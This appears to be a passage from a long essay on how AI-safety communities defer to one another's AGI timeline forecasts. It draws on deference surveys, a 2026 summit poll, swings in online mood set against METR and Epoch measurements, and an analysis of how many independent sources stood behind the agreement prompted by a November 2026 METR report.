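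A community can also shift its views away from those of people it distrusts. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller called this "anti-deference" and gave the example of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that deep learning can lead to AGI. If nobody in AI safety takes Marcus seriously, his doubts may make people there expect AGI even sooner. That would be a mistake unless Marcus is wrong more often than chance. Name-calling makes this mistake easier to make, and Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that online debate about AI risk has become tribal, with labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist".

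### Whom 91 people said they followed

Clarke attached a short survey to the post, asking people whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. They could name themselves. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reported the answers of the 91 respondents.

The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, and each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, had written a long report that estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, using the human brain and other biological systems as guides. Four people formed a middle group, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them:

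- Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*
- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)
- Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy

Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but left the same six answers on top.

Clarke and a colleague, McCaffary, thought that some of these five outsiders relied on the same assumptions and arguments. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report in one group, Yudkowsky and MIRI in another, and Kokotajlo in a group of his own. By this sorting, the five most popular names were effectively closer to three separate sources. Clarke also suspected that some of the less popular names deferred to people in the main groups, which would mean there was more copying than the answers showed.

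Respondents named a wider variety of people than Clarke expected, but Clarke also concluded that one person who talked to many people about timelines could shift the community's beliefs more than expected. Respondents gave relatively little weight to the forecasting site Metaculus and to surveys of AI researchers. Clarke approved of this, partly because many of the researchers had given inconsistent answers and forecasting AGI isn't their job. Vasco Grilo replied that Epoch AI's own weighting of published forecasts gave more weight to Metaculus and less to Cotra than these respondents did.

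### Whether "my own view" meant that

Clarke was among the first to doubt that the popularity of "myself" showed that many respondents had independent opinions. Having a view of one's own is prestigious in these communities, so people who had one, or thought they did, had more reason to respond. Another commenter thought anonymity wouldn't solve this, because people may not like admitting even to themselves that they have no view of their own, and suggested that the results showed whom people *claim* to defer to.

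One respondent later said they had probably answered "inside view", a common name for one's own reading of the evidence, but actually had confusion, some disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions picked up from the people around them. Cotra had said 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo had said five or seven years. Those numbers had shaped the respondent's beliefs, even though the respondent would have given them less weight on a first encounter.

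Respondents to the survey also had to decide for themselves how much checking makes a borrowed argument their own. Someone who spent half an hour putting new numbers into Cotra's model could reasonably have answered either "myself" or "Cotra".

Anyone who saw the post could respond, so the 91 respondents were probably not typical even of the two forums. People who defer without noticing had little reason to open a post about deference. The survey therefore probably understates the amount of copying, though by an unknown amount.

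Nobody appears to have repeated the survey, which closed around the time ChatGPT's release drew a much larger public to the subject. Today's answers would surely include different names. The survey is still the most direct evidence that a community's timelines can depend on a few people's work.

### Fifty-nine people before a summit

A newer survey avoids some of the problems of judging opinion from a social media feed. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on reducing threats to humanity's survival, including those from AI, asked attendees when they expected AGI to arrive. Fifty-nine agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Everyone answered the same question, and each person counted once, however often they post online.

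In this question, AGI meant an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counts if machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone has built them.

| | Year with a 25% chance of AGI | Year with a 50% chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 48 | 59 |
| Median answer | 2030 | 2033 |
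| Middle half of answers | 2028–2031 | 2031–2036 |
| Earliest and latest answers | 2026–2040 | 2027–2045 |

The definition includes physical work, and several attendees said this made their dates later. One attendee's dates would have been one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs, because robots seemed likely to be the last obstacle.

The middle half, 2031 to 2036, shows how closely these people's midpoints agreed, not how confident each of them was that AGI would arrive in those years. In January 2026 Kokotajlo put a 10% chance on superintelligence by 2027 and a 90% chance on its arriving by 2195, a spread of 168 years. Fifty-nine people with spreads like his could all give 2033 as their midpoint and still each be very unsure when AGI will arrive.

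The attendees' median was also 17 years earlier than the 2050 estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, even though the panel's definition of AGI left out physical work. Definitions alone can therefore hardly explain the whole gap, and the obvious remaining explanation is the difference in who was asked.

### Who was in the room

The organisers warned that their respondents had chosen to work on existential risk and so had probably already concluded that it deserved attention. A commenter, titotal, argued that this kind of selection also affects timeline estimates, because people who think AGI is far off have less reason to make a career of AI safety. Titotal added that people who worry mainly about the harms of present systems tend to call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

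Emrik had raised the same problem in a 2022 comment on Clarke's post, comparing it with religion. In a survey of philosophers, 70% of specialists in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with 16% of all respondents. The specialists know the arguments best, but many of them presumably chose the subject because they already believed, so an outsider can't tell how much of the 70% comes from knowledge and how much from self-selection.

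At the summit, 73% of respondents thought there was at least an even chance of AGI by the end of 2035. If people with that view were ten times as likely as other AI specialists to attend (the ten is a guess), only about 21% of the wider group would hold it. If they were three times as likely, the figure would be 47%. Unlike a feed's posting ratio, though, this selection may partly reflect evidence, because some of these people went into AI safety after studying AI and deciding that it was moving fast.

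A commenter called Jan thought the problem went beyond self-selection to an "echo chamber" effect. He said the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with certain ideas, then recommended memos by some of the best-known proponents of those ideas. They then polled the attendees and presented the results as the agreement of the field's leaders. His main example was the attendees' enthusiasm for more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, work that several widely read memos had promoted. Jan guessed that the invited circle represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

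One of the organisers replied that the first point was fair, since the event was about existential risk, and that the second was partly fair, because the agenda and some popular memos had stressed the danger of an AI-enabled takeover. But the organisers had soon begun ranking memos by attendees' votes, and the one who replied thought, without full data, that many people had filled in the survey before reading any memos. This organiser thought the effect was real but smaller than Jan implied.

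Jan's complaint about the memos matters less for timelines than for funding, the question he raised it about. A memo can change what someone wants to fund within a week, but most attendees had probably had a date for AGI in mind for years. His complaint about the guest list applies to both questions. Another commenter listed five other schools of thought: MIRI, the Pause AI campaign, academic machine learning, researchers who study how many AI systems and institutions interact, and Anthropic. An attendee said that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The commenter suggested that a better test was whether the organisers had invited each school's strongest critics of the prevailing view, and guessed that the summit would get a middling score.

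The organisers also didn't ask how each attendee had arrived at their date. Many attendees probably follow the same few forecasters, given Clarke's results. If so, their answers are not fifty-nine independent sources, even though they answered privately and the question was well defined.

### Whether copying makes timelines too short or too long

People who agree that members of AI communities copy each other's timelines still disagree about whether the copying makes them shorter or longer. The dispute came up in *What will the twenties look like if AGI is 30 years away*, a LessWrong thread that Kokotajlo started some time after March 2021. He asked what people with "long timelines" (he meant twenty years or more) expected of the next decade.

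The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to calling twenty years "long". He argued that it made a radical position sound like the default and would give people a false impression of consensus. The most thorough investigation available, Cotra's, had a median about 35 years away, and surveys of machine-learning experts gave still later dates. Ngo was particularly worried about information cascades because he knew of almost no solid defence of short timelines, public or private.

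Kokotajlo answered that calling ten years "short" had the same fault in reverse. He said there was no consensus, and that the people whose views he respected had medians between two and forty years away. He and Ngo agreed to drop both labels and use numbers, and Kokotajlo added a note to his post recommending that everyone do the same. Kokotajlo remembered Cotra's number as 2050, but Ngo looked it up and found 2055.

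But Kokotajlo thought cascades were one of the main reasons people's timelines were as *long* as they were. His evidence came partly from *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a March 2021 post that asked readers to imagine having 2020's algorithms and a trillion times as much computing power, and to say how likely it was that someone could then build transformative AI. Readers gave both their own view and their view after taking other people's into account, and their own views implied notably shorter timelines. He added that people who expected AGI within fifteen years often kept quiet, or were vague about their arguments for fear of spreading dangerous information, and that the public thought short timelines were crazier than long ones. He called the first two points weak evidence.

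The poll suggests that deliberate deference lengthened timelines among his readers. It can't show that the shorter dates were more accurate, or that they were the readers' own. If someone had picked up an early date from friends, as the survey respondent did, the poll would count that date as an independent view.

Critics have since revived the opposite complaint. In April 2025 one of them described the AI safety community on the EA Forum as people saying ever smaller numbers to each other, first ten years, then five, then three, then two. Another writer reported asking more than five people connected with funding about research on enhancing human intelligence, all of whom brushed it off because timelines were short. In a different exchange, two people with different timelines agreed that popular coverage leaned towards very early dates and didn't reflect what AI safety people generally believed.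 One of them blamed the way social media rewards surprising predictions.

Both accounts can be right, because they describe different kinds of copying. People who adjust their estimates on purpose usually move towards outsiders, whose dates tend to be later. Others absorb dates without noticing from the people they spend time with, as Lifland suspects he did in 2024. Those dates tend to be early in an AI safety office, but could easily be later in a university department.

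Opinion has since moved toward Kokotajlo's view. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, observes in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that people said to have long timelines once expected transformative AI in thirty or more years and now expect it in ten to twenty, while "short" has come to mean two to five. This shift is weak evidence of how much copying there had been. A cascade that had been holding the dates back could explain it, since modest news is enough to break a cascade, but AI improved so much after 2021 that independent forecasters would have shortened their timelines too.

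### Keeping two numbers

The most popular remedy is to keep your own estimate separate from the one you reach after listening to others. *Independent impressions*, by Michael Aird (posting as MichaelA, 2021), defines an independent impression as what you would believe if you ignored what other people believe and how much you trust their judgement. You can use their reasons, as far as you know them, but not the mere fact that they hold the view. Your all-things-considered belief is the one you reach after counting that fact too.

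According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Independent impression*, Rolf Nelson complained on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 that there was no accepted name for the opinion people held before they factored in the opinions of others. Hal Finney took up the point in a post there. The concept then saw little use until about 2017, when posts by Katja Grace revived it. According to the same entry, Gregory Lewis drew a similar line around that time between his "credence by my lights" and his "credence all things considered".

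Posting an estimate already adjusted for other people's views can hide disagreement. Suppose Priya's own reading of the evidence gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 and Leo's gives 60%. They talk, respect each other equally, and both move to 40%. If they post 40%, a stranger sees two people who agree and can't tell that they read the evidence very differently. If they post 20% and 60%, the stranger can see the disagreement, ask about it, and still take the average.

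Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research follows this practice with some reservations. Commenting on Ord's essay, he gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance that it would within five. He said he usually gives numbers closer to his own view to avoid deference cascades. Taking other people's views into account widens his estimate and moves its median later, but also slightly raises the chance he gives to very early dates. He doubts that his own view can ever be cleanly separated from other people's, since it comes from talking to many different people. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) was based on interviews with people in the field, and the interviewer also asked them to answer from their own model of the world as far as possible and not to defer.

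Thomas Larsen, a colleague of Kokotajlo's at the AI Futures Project, goes further and thinks people should generally give their own view even when they expect this to make them less accurate, because their listeners learn more from it. He argues that when everyone keeps updating on everyone else, fewer new ideas appear, cascades form, and people end up with vaguer versions of beliefs than the person who first worked them out. One researcher is uneasy about giving probabilities at all, because they add to cascades and mix what the forecaster understands with guesses, such as how many people will be doing original AI research in fifteen years. Without numbers, though, readers would have only vague words like "soon".

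Clarke suggested that people without a view of their own name their source, saying, for example, that they follow Cotra because she appears to have thought about the question more than anyone else, or admit that they have no independent view and don't know whom to follow. Clarke also recommended asking other people how they arrived at their dates. Gaensbauer had tried this for a year and found that people either didn't answer or said they had heard it from a lot of people. A reader who asks forty accounts may get only a dozen useful replies, but if nine of those name the same forecaster, she has learned more about her feed than she would from another month of reading it.

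She should also ask what they did with the source's number, because "deferring" can mean several things, as the commenter aaron_mai pointed out under Clarke's post. Suppose someone is 70% sure that AGI is near and hears that a forecaster she trusts is 60% sure. If she adopts the forecaster's number, she drops to 60%, and if she averages the two, she drops to 65%. But if both of them started from even odds and have separate evidence, the forecaster's 60% is further evidence that AGI is near, and multiplying the odds takes her up to 78%. Multiplying the odds is wrong for friends who read the same posts, because their evidence isn't separate.

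### The case for deferring anyway

Deference can still be reasonable. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* calls it so, especially for people who don't know much about AI yet or haven't spent long on the arguments, and then considers how much deference Yudkowsky's record justifies. Somebody who must decide this month whether to change jobs can't first become an expert on computing power and algorithms. It would also be wasteful for everyone to try, because some people are better placed to study AI, others to study politics, and others to combine specialists' views into a single best estimate.

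Larsen says he would defer to someone with a good record on the exact subject, or someone in a field, such as mathematics, that rewards people for being verifiably right. He would also defer to someone whose arguments on the subject keep proving correct, or who is honest and much cleverer than he is. AI timelines meet the condition about verifiability poorly, since nobody can yet check a predicted date for AGI.

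A commenter who disagreed with Larsen thought that this uncertainty should make people trust their own views less as well. If there are no clear experts, combining several partly independent opinions is probably still better than relying on one person's reasoning, even an expert's. Reasoning for yourself doesn't protect you from groupthink either, because the people around you affect which counterarguments you look for and what seems plausible at first. As a compromise, the commenter suggested arguing from your own view but acting on one that gives some weight to other people's.

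*Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a post from March 2026, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite direction. It begins with the tempting thought that cleverer people have already considered everything, so a newcomer might as well roll a die. It ranks blindly following bad sources as the worst alternative and blindly following better ones as a little less bad. Choosing to follow someone after learning why they believe what they do is better, and developing good judgement about the technical questions is best. The post warns cautious people that thinking about whom to trust can feel rigorous and humble while being a way to avoid ever forming a view.

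## Online mood against measured AI progress, 2024 to 2026

Asking people whom they follow can show where a feed's opinions come from. Testing whether those opinions respond to AI itself requires comparing them with something that posting can't change. Between late 2024 and early 2026, online opinion about AI timelines reversed three times, while the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons kept rising. This is close to a natural experiment on what changes online opinion, though a very small one.

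### The "wall" and the rush after it

In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Other outlets ran similar stories about other companies, and for several weeks many people online argued that AI had "hit a wall". Sam Altman replied in a post that there was no wall.

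Measured progress had sped up months earlier. 80,000 Hours, the careers-advice organization whose podcast Rob Wiblin hosts, cites Epoch's finding that the best available model improved twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Wiblin dates the change to September 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived, and puts the new pace at two to three times the old one. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, work through a problem at length before answering. Whichever date is right, people were declaring an end to progress while the index was rising faster than at any time since 2022.

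The gloomy stories did have some basis, but they were mainly about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment written two years later, gw (2026) calls it basically common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during that period. The leaks were probably right about pretraining, but people repeated them as a claim about AI in general. As 80,000 Hours explains, AI companies scale up one ingredient until the returns shrink and then move on to another. News that one ingredient is running out therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know what is about to replace it.

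OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and opinion shifted toward shorter timelines within weeks. In January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the company was now confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected "a country of geniuses in a data centre" within two or three. *AI 2027* came out in April, and 80,000 Hours thinks it shifted the mood further because so many people read or watched it. The excitement exceeded even its writers' own forecast, which put the first superhuman coder about a year and a half later than their story does.

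This time people had good grounds for thinking that AI was improving quickly, but it had also been improving quickly in November, when the same feeds were full of talk that progress had hit a wall. The main difference was that by January people could use a reasoning model or had seen o3's results, and could see these models solve problems that earlier ones had failed badly.

### Gloom about a model that was on trend

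OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. In the public imagination it was "a massive flop", as Wiblin puts it, although it sat in the middle of the faster trend on Epoch's index. METR's time horizons give the same picture. The newsletter Understanding AI lists METR's estimates for several models, and from these and the release dates one can work out how quickly the horizon was doubling:

| Model | Released | Time horizon (50% success) | Months per doubling since the model above |
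|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 2 |

The estimates are rough, especially for later models, but the supposed flop came after eight months of unusually fast improvement. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's enlarged set of tasks, compares the old estimate of one doubling every seven months (about 3.3-fold growth a year) with a recent pace of about tenfold a year.

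METR's published numbers were different in August 2025 because it had not yet enlarged its task set. In a LessWrong thread, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gave GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes, against 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, which had come out in April. That implies a doubling time of about six and a half months, slightly faster than the long-run trend but slower than many in the thread had hoped. At 80% success, GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes and the previous best was 20. One commenter took these results as strong evidence against the steepening curve in *AI 2027*, which put the horizon at four hours by the end of the year. That was a reasonable conclusion about one aggressive forecast, but by the time such conclusions reached a wider audience, many people took them to mean that progress was slowing down.

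At the start of 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a site that combines users' probability estimates, expected AGI in July 2031, on a demanding definition. By the end of the year they expected it in November 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. The expected wait had grown from six and a half years to nearly eight, even though AI had improved about as fast that year as it ever had. Metaculus forecasters moved in the same direction as everyone else, although the site is supposed to be steadier than a social media feed.

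They may have had good reasons. A forecast depends on future progress, and several technical arguments suggested that the recent pace couldn't last:

- Companies had trained reasoning models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and hoped the skill would spread to messier work. It mostly hadn't.
- More than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to come from giving them longer to think, and there weren't enough chips to lengthen that time another hundredfold.
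- Training by trial and error used computing power very inefficiently. Toby Ord estimated that it might yield a millionth as much learning per unit of computation as pretraining had.
- AI systems didn't learn on the job as a new employee does, so they stopped improving soon after starting a task.

These are real arguments that a reader could weigh, but she should not have counted how often she saw them. Wiblin traces the mood inside the industry largely to a series of interviews by one podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel. 80,000 Hours credits the best public analysis of the computing costs to one person, Ord, who had to infer many of the numbers because the companies keep them secret. The best-known of Patel's interviews was with Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who said that AI agents were "slop" and would take another decade to work. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company, dates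 the interview to October 17 and points out that *AI 2027* had been launched on the same podcast six months earlier, so a lot of listeners will have picked up both moods from the same host.

Some of these arguments have not held up well. Wiblin had found them persuasive enough to make a video about them, but in July 2026 he concluded that longer thinking time had mattered less than people believed. He had already said in the earlier piece that he wasn't confident in the reasoning, because the companies had always found something else to scale.

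### Two opposite consensuses at once

AI insiders were disappointed in autumn 2025, but most still expected AGI within a decade or so. According to 80,000 Hours, journalists and academics had a different consensus: GPT-5 had shown that progress had more or less stopped, AI didn't make people more productive, and the companies were close to bankruptcy. The two groups seemed to hardly interact.

A reader of either feed would have seen near-unanimity, but the two views can't both be right. At least one group was therefore nearly unanimous about something false, and it would have looked as convincing to its own readers as a group that was right. When neighboring communities each agree internally on opposite views, unanimity in one of them is little evidence that its view is right (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

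Both sides had real evidence. Patel's own summary was that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. Someone who followed benchmarks and someone who followed how offices used AI could both make accurate observations all year and end up disagreeing more. Epoch's index shows that progress had not stopped, but it doesn't show how long AI would take to change ordinary work.

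### December 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025. During December, tens of thousands of programmers who used it through Claude Code, the company's coding tool, reported that agents had become really good. Some posted whole games and apps that Claude had built over 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt. Karpathy, who had called agents slop two months earlier, wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared the new agents to a powerful alien tool.

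METR estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, about twice its first figure for GPT-5. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* calls this the fastest sustained improvement METR had recorded, but also gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That range runs from below GPT-5's estimate to about nine times that estimate. This measurement alone couldn't rule out that the model was no better than GPT-5, so the programmers' reports added evidence that it couldn't yet provide.

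The obstacles people had discussed all autumn, such as AI's inability to learn on the job, had not changed. Wiblin's explanation is that more scaling and training made mistakes rarer at each step, until handing over a well-specified task became quicker than doing it oneself. Steady improvement can therefore look like a sudden leap. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36% of such tasks. At 99.5%, it finishes 78%. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of 1.5 percentage points, while a programmer would notice that the agent had gone from usually failing to usually succeeding.

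### Why the December reports were better evidence

The December programmers had used coding agents all year and had mostly complained that the agents were too unreliable. If Opus 4.5 had been as unreliable as its predecessors, they would presumably have kept complaining. Most of the autumn pessimists' posts were probably weaker evidence, because someone repeating a podcast argument about learning on the job would have posted it whether or not the next model was about to become useful, and thousands did post it weeks before a useful model arrived.

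Each programmer also had her own evidence, like the participants in the urn experiments who each drew a ball. She gave Claude work she understood and checked the result. Hearing about it from others may have prompted her to try it, but she wasn't just repeating what they said. Karpathy's post deserved extra weight because it contradicted what he had said in public so recently and couldn't have been predicted from his earlier posts.

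The reports were still biased in several ways. People judge their own speed badly. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which experienced developers did tasks with and without AI. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterward that it had made them about 20% faster. In a second experiment with late-2025 tools, returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. As METR (2026) explains, both confidence intervals included zero, and the true speedup could be much larger because the developers and tasks that stood to gain most tended to drop out. The later results therefore pointed to a speedup, as December's posts did, but couldn't confirm its size.

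Delighted users post more than other users. Data on what people did are less skewed by this because they include people who never post. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic noted that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and some of those projects will have adopted agents because everyone else seemed to be doing so, but installing a tool and continuing to use it takes more commitment than writing an excited post.

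The larger problem is that tens of thousands of people tried the same model, Opus 4.5, on the same kind of work. Their posts were strong evidence that it could do a lot of programming, but much weaker evidence about when AI will do most other work. Programming is where AI is strongest, because a computer can check code automatically and the companies had made it their priority. Wiblin found in mid-2026 that models still struggled to run a small business. A reader who brought her AGI date forward as far as the December mood implied was treating evidence about one occupation as evidence about all of them.

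### Spring 2026: one graph and a panic

The mood kept rising after the new year. According to Understanding AI, the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 did much to create the impression that AI was accelerating. Coast FM's February 25 news story *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) opens by describing the whole tech world as hanging on updates to METR's graph, and says the latest results turned the dial "from feverish to panicked".

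By then, the graph was getting less reliable. The best models were completing nearly all of METR's tasks, so METR could say little more than that they often finished work that takes a person 12 to 24 hours. Horizons also make AI look more capable than it is, for reasons rarely mentioned on social media. Wiblin lists some of them. The people METR timed were new to the code they were working on, and an employee who knew it well might have needed as little as a tenth of the time. And by METR's rule of thumb, a model at its 50% horizon always succeeds at about a third of tasks, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest, rather than having an even chance on each.

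Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted held-out data. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. These models arrived in 2024, more than a year before the online panic began, so the acceleration was older than the panic implied.

In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compared three explanations for a newer jump that came with Anthropic's Mythos model. Mythos might be about five times larger than its predecessors, since it cost about five times as much to use. AI might be acquiring general skills at long tasks. Or it might be making Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress had tripled, which Todd doubted. He prefers to watch revenue because it is the hardest measure to game. Wiblin reports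 that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualized rate of 700% over the six months to July.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project also moved their forecasts earlier. They were forecasting the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Kokotajlo's timelines had lengthened in 2025 before shortening in 2026, and those on Metaculus and in the feeds had done the same. The forecasters gave detailed reasons each time, but a reader who saw them and her feed change direction together couldn't treat one as confirming the other.

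### The November 2026 report

The clearest case of agreement growing from a single source began on November 5, 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and had held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

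The public part of the evidence rests on AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index, which also covers models the company hasn't released. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR settled on "around twice", and wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to messier work.

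Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR itself disclosed the redactions and wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The forecasters named METR's assessment as the biggest single cause of the change. They also put the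 chance that AI could do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

They read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, which is roughly what you get by attributing 80% of a 1.9-fold pace to AI. This surprised them because in August even Kokotajlo's version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

### Tracing the agreement to its sources

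Other well-known writers reached similar conclusions within a week, so by mid-November a reader could easily have found ten respected people who had moved toward 2027. Six were the AI Futures authors. The table lists the other four and what each relied on.

| Who | Conclusion | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (six authors) | AI researchers replace human ones in 2027 | METR's assessment; Anthropic's published charts |
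| Ajeya Cotra | Simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year | METR's public report |
| Tom Davidson | Much shorter timelines, more caution about runaway progress | METR's public report |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Small change, having moved earlier | Anthropic's earlier documents and statements; METR's report |
| Benjamin Todd | AI research plausibly near full automation by the end of 2027 | Anthropic's data on automation |

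Cotra, who wrote *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), now works at METR, but she had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. She thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her draft and Ryan Greenblatt for help with the modeling. Kokotajlo and Lifland published their own update four days later. A list of separate experts would have included all of these people, but they were reading the same document and discussing it with each other.

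Cotra added her own argument about what METR's number implies. AI can improve through better methods or more computing power. If AI is speeding up only the methods, they must advance two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers and experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the researchers' speedup has to be the square of the methods' speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Since new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, she thinks the researchers' speedup needed today may be about 10 times.

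She notes that this lines up with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speedup at around 12 times. That match is weaker support than it looks, because her estimate is loose enough to agree with a wide range of reports. METR (2026) had earlier judged an Anthropic staff survey about AI use to be little evidence, because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but calls this almost certainly an overstatement of their real gain in productivity.

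The AI Futures Project also offered six methods of forecasting, which look like six separate routes to 2027:

- Extrapolating the recent pace of progress gave July or September 2027. The recent pace came from METR's assessment.
- The project's full model gave February 2027, after the forecasters kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of the speedup.
- Extrapolating how much each point on the index speeds up software research gave July or December 2027, depending partly on whether the staff's own estimates of their speedup were accurate.
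- Extrapolating those staff estimates alone gave mid-2028.
- Extrapolating Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI does gave late 2027.
- A toy model of Davidson's gave some time in 2027, on the condition that AI can keep accelerating through better software alone.

The first two rely on a number that METR got from Anthropic's data. The next three depend on figures Anthropic produced about itself. Davidson's model assumes runaway feedback, which is what a reader would most like evidence for. If Anthropic's internal measurements are misleading, nearly all of these dates would be wrong for the same reason.

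The formula for the effective number of sources gives a rough figure for this, using a guess at r, the correlation between the forecasters' errors. I think 0.7 seems reasonable because they would share most of their possible errors, with the other 0.3 for their separate judgments about bottlenecks and extrapolation. Ten forecasters then count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.7), or about 1.4 independent sources. They count as about 1.8 if r is 0.5 and 1.1 if r is 0.9.

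A more generous estimate could count kinds of evidence instead of people. The three kinds are METR's assessment, public tests of released models, and customers' spending and behavior. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to 3/1.6, or about 1.9, independent sources. By either method, the November agreement was worth roughly one or two independent opinions.

METR's assessment should still count, and it is better than most single sources. METR controlled its own conclusions, which went further than Anthropic's public ones. In August Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version of the same document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk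 Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The assessment is also more credible because the researchers didn't expect its result, so they are less likely to have found it because they were looking for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was struck by how many people it surprised, including METR's own team, which had not expected substantial acceleration. In February, Thomas Kwa at METR had published a model in which AI would do 99% of AI research in about 2032. He had simplified it from the AI Futures model, so it wasn't an independent estimate either.

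Greenblatt's change of mind, for example, was informative because he had said beforehand what evidence would move him, so readers could tell whether he was responding to it. He had doubted Anthropic's April claim that Mythos made its staff four times as productive, expecting a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he said he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe the claim.

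### What the critics found

The strongest objection came from the blogger nostalgebraist, in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast, but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's rate of improvement appears to have doubled just as suddenly in late 2025. The two companies each sped up once, about a year apart, so the leading edge of the industry did not speed up twice, to four times its original pace. Perhaps Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

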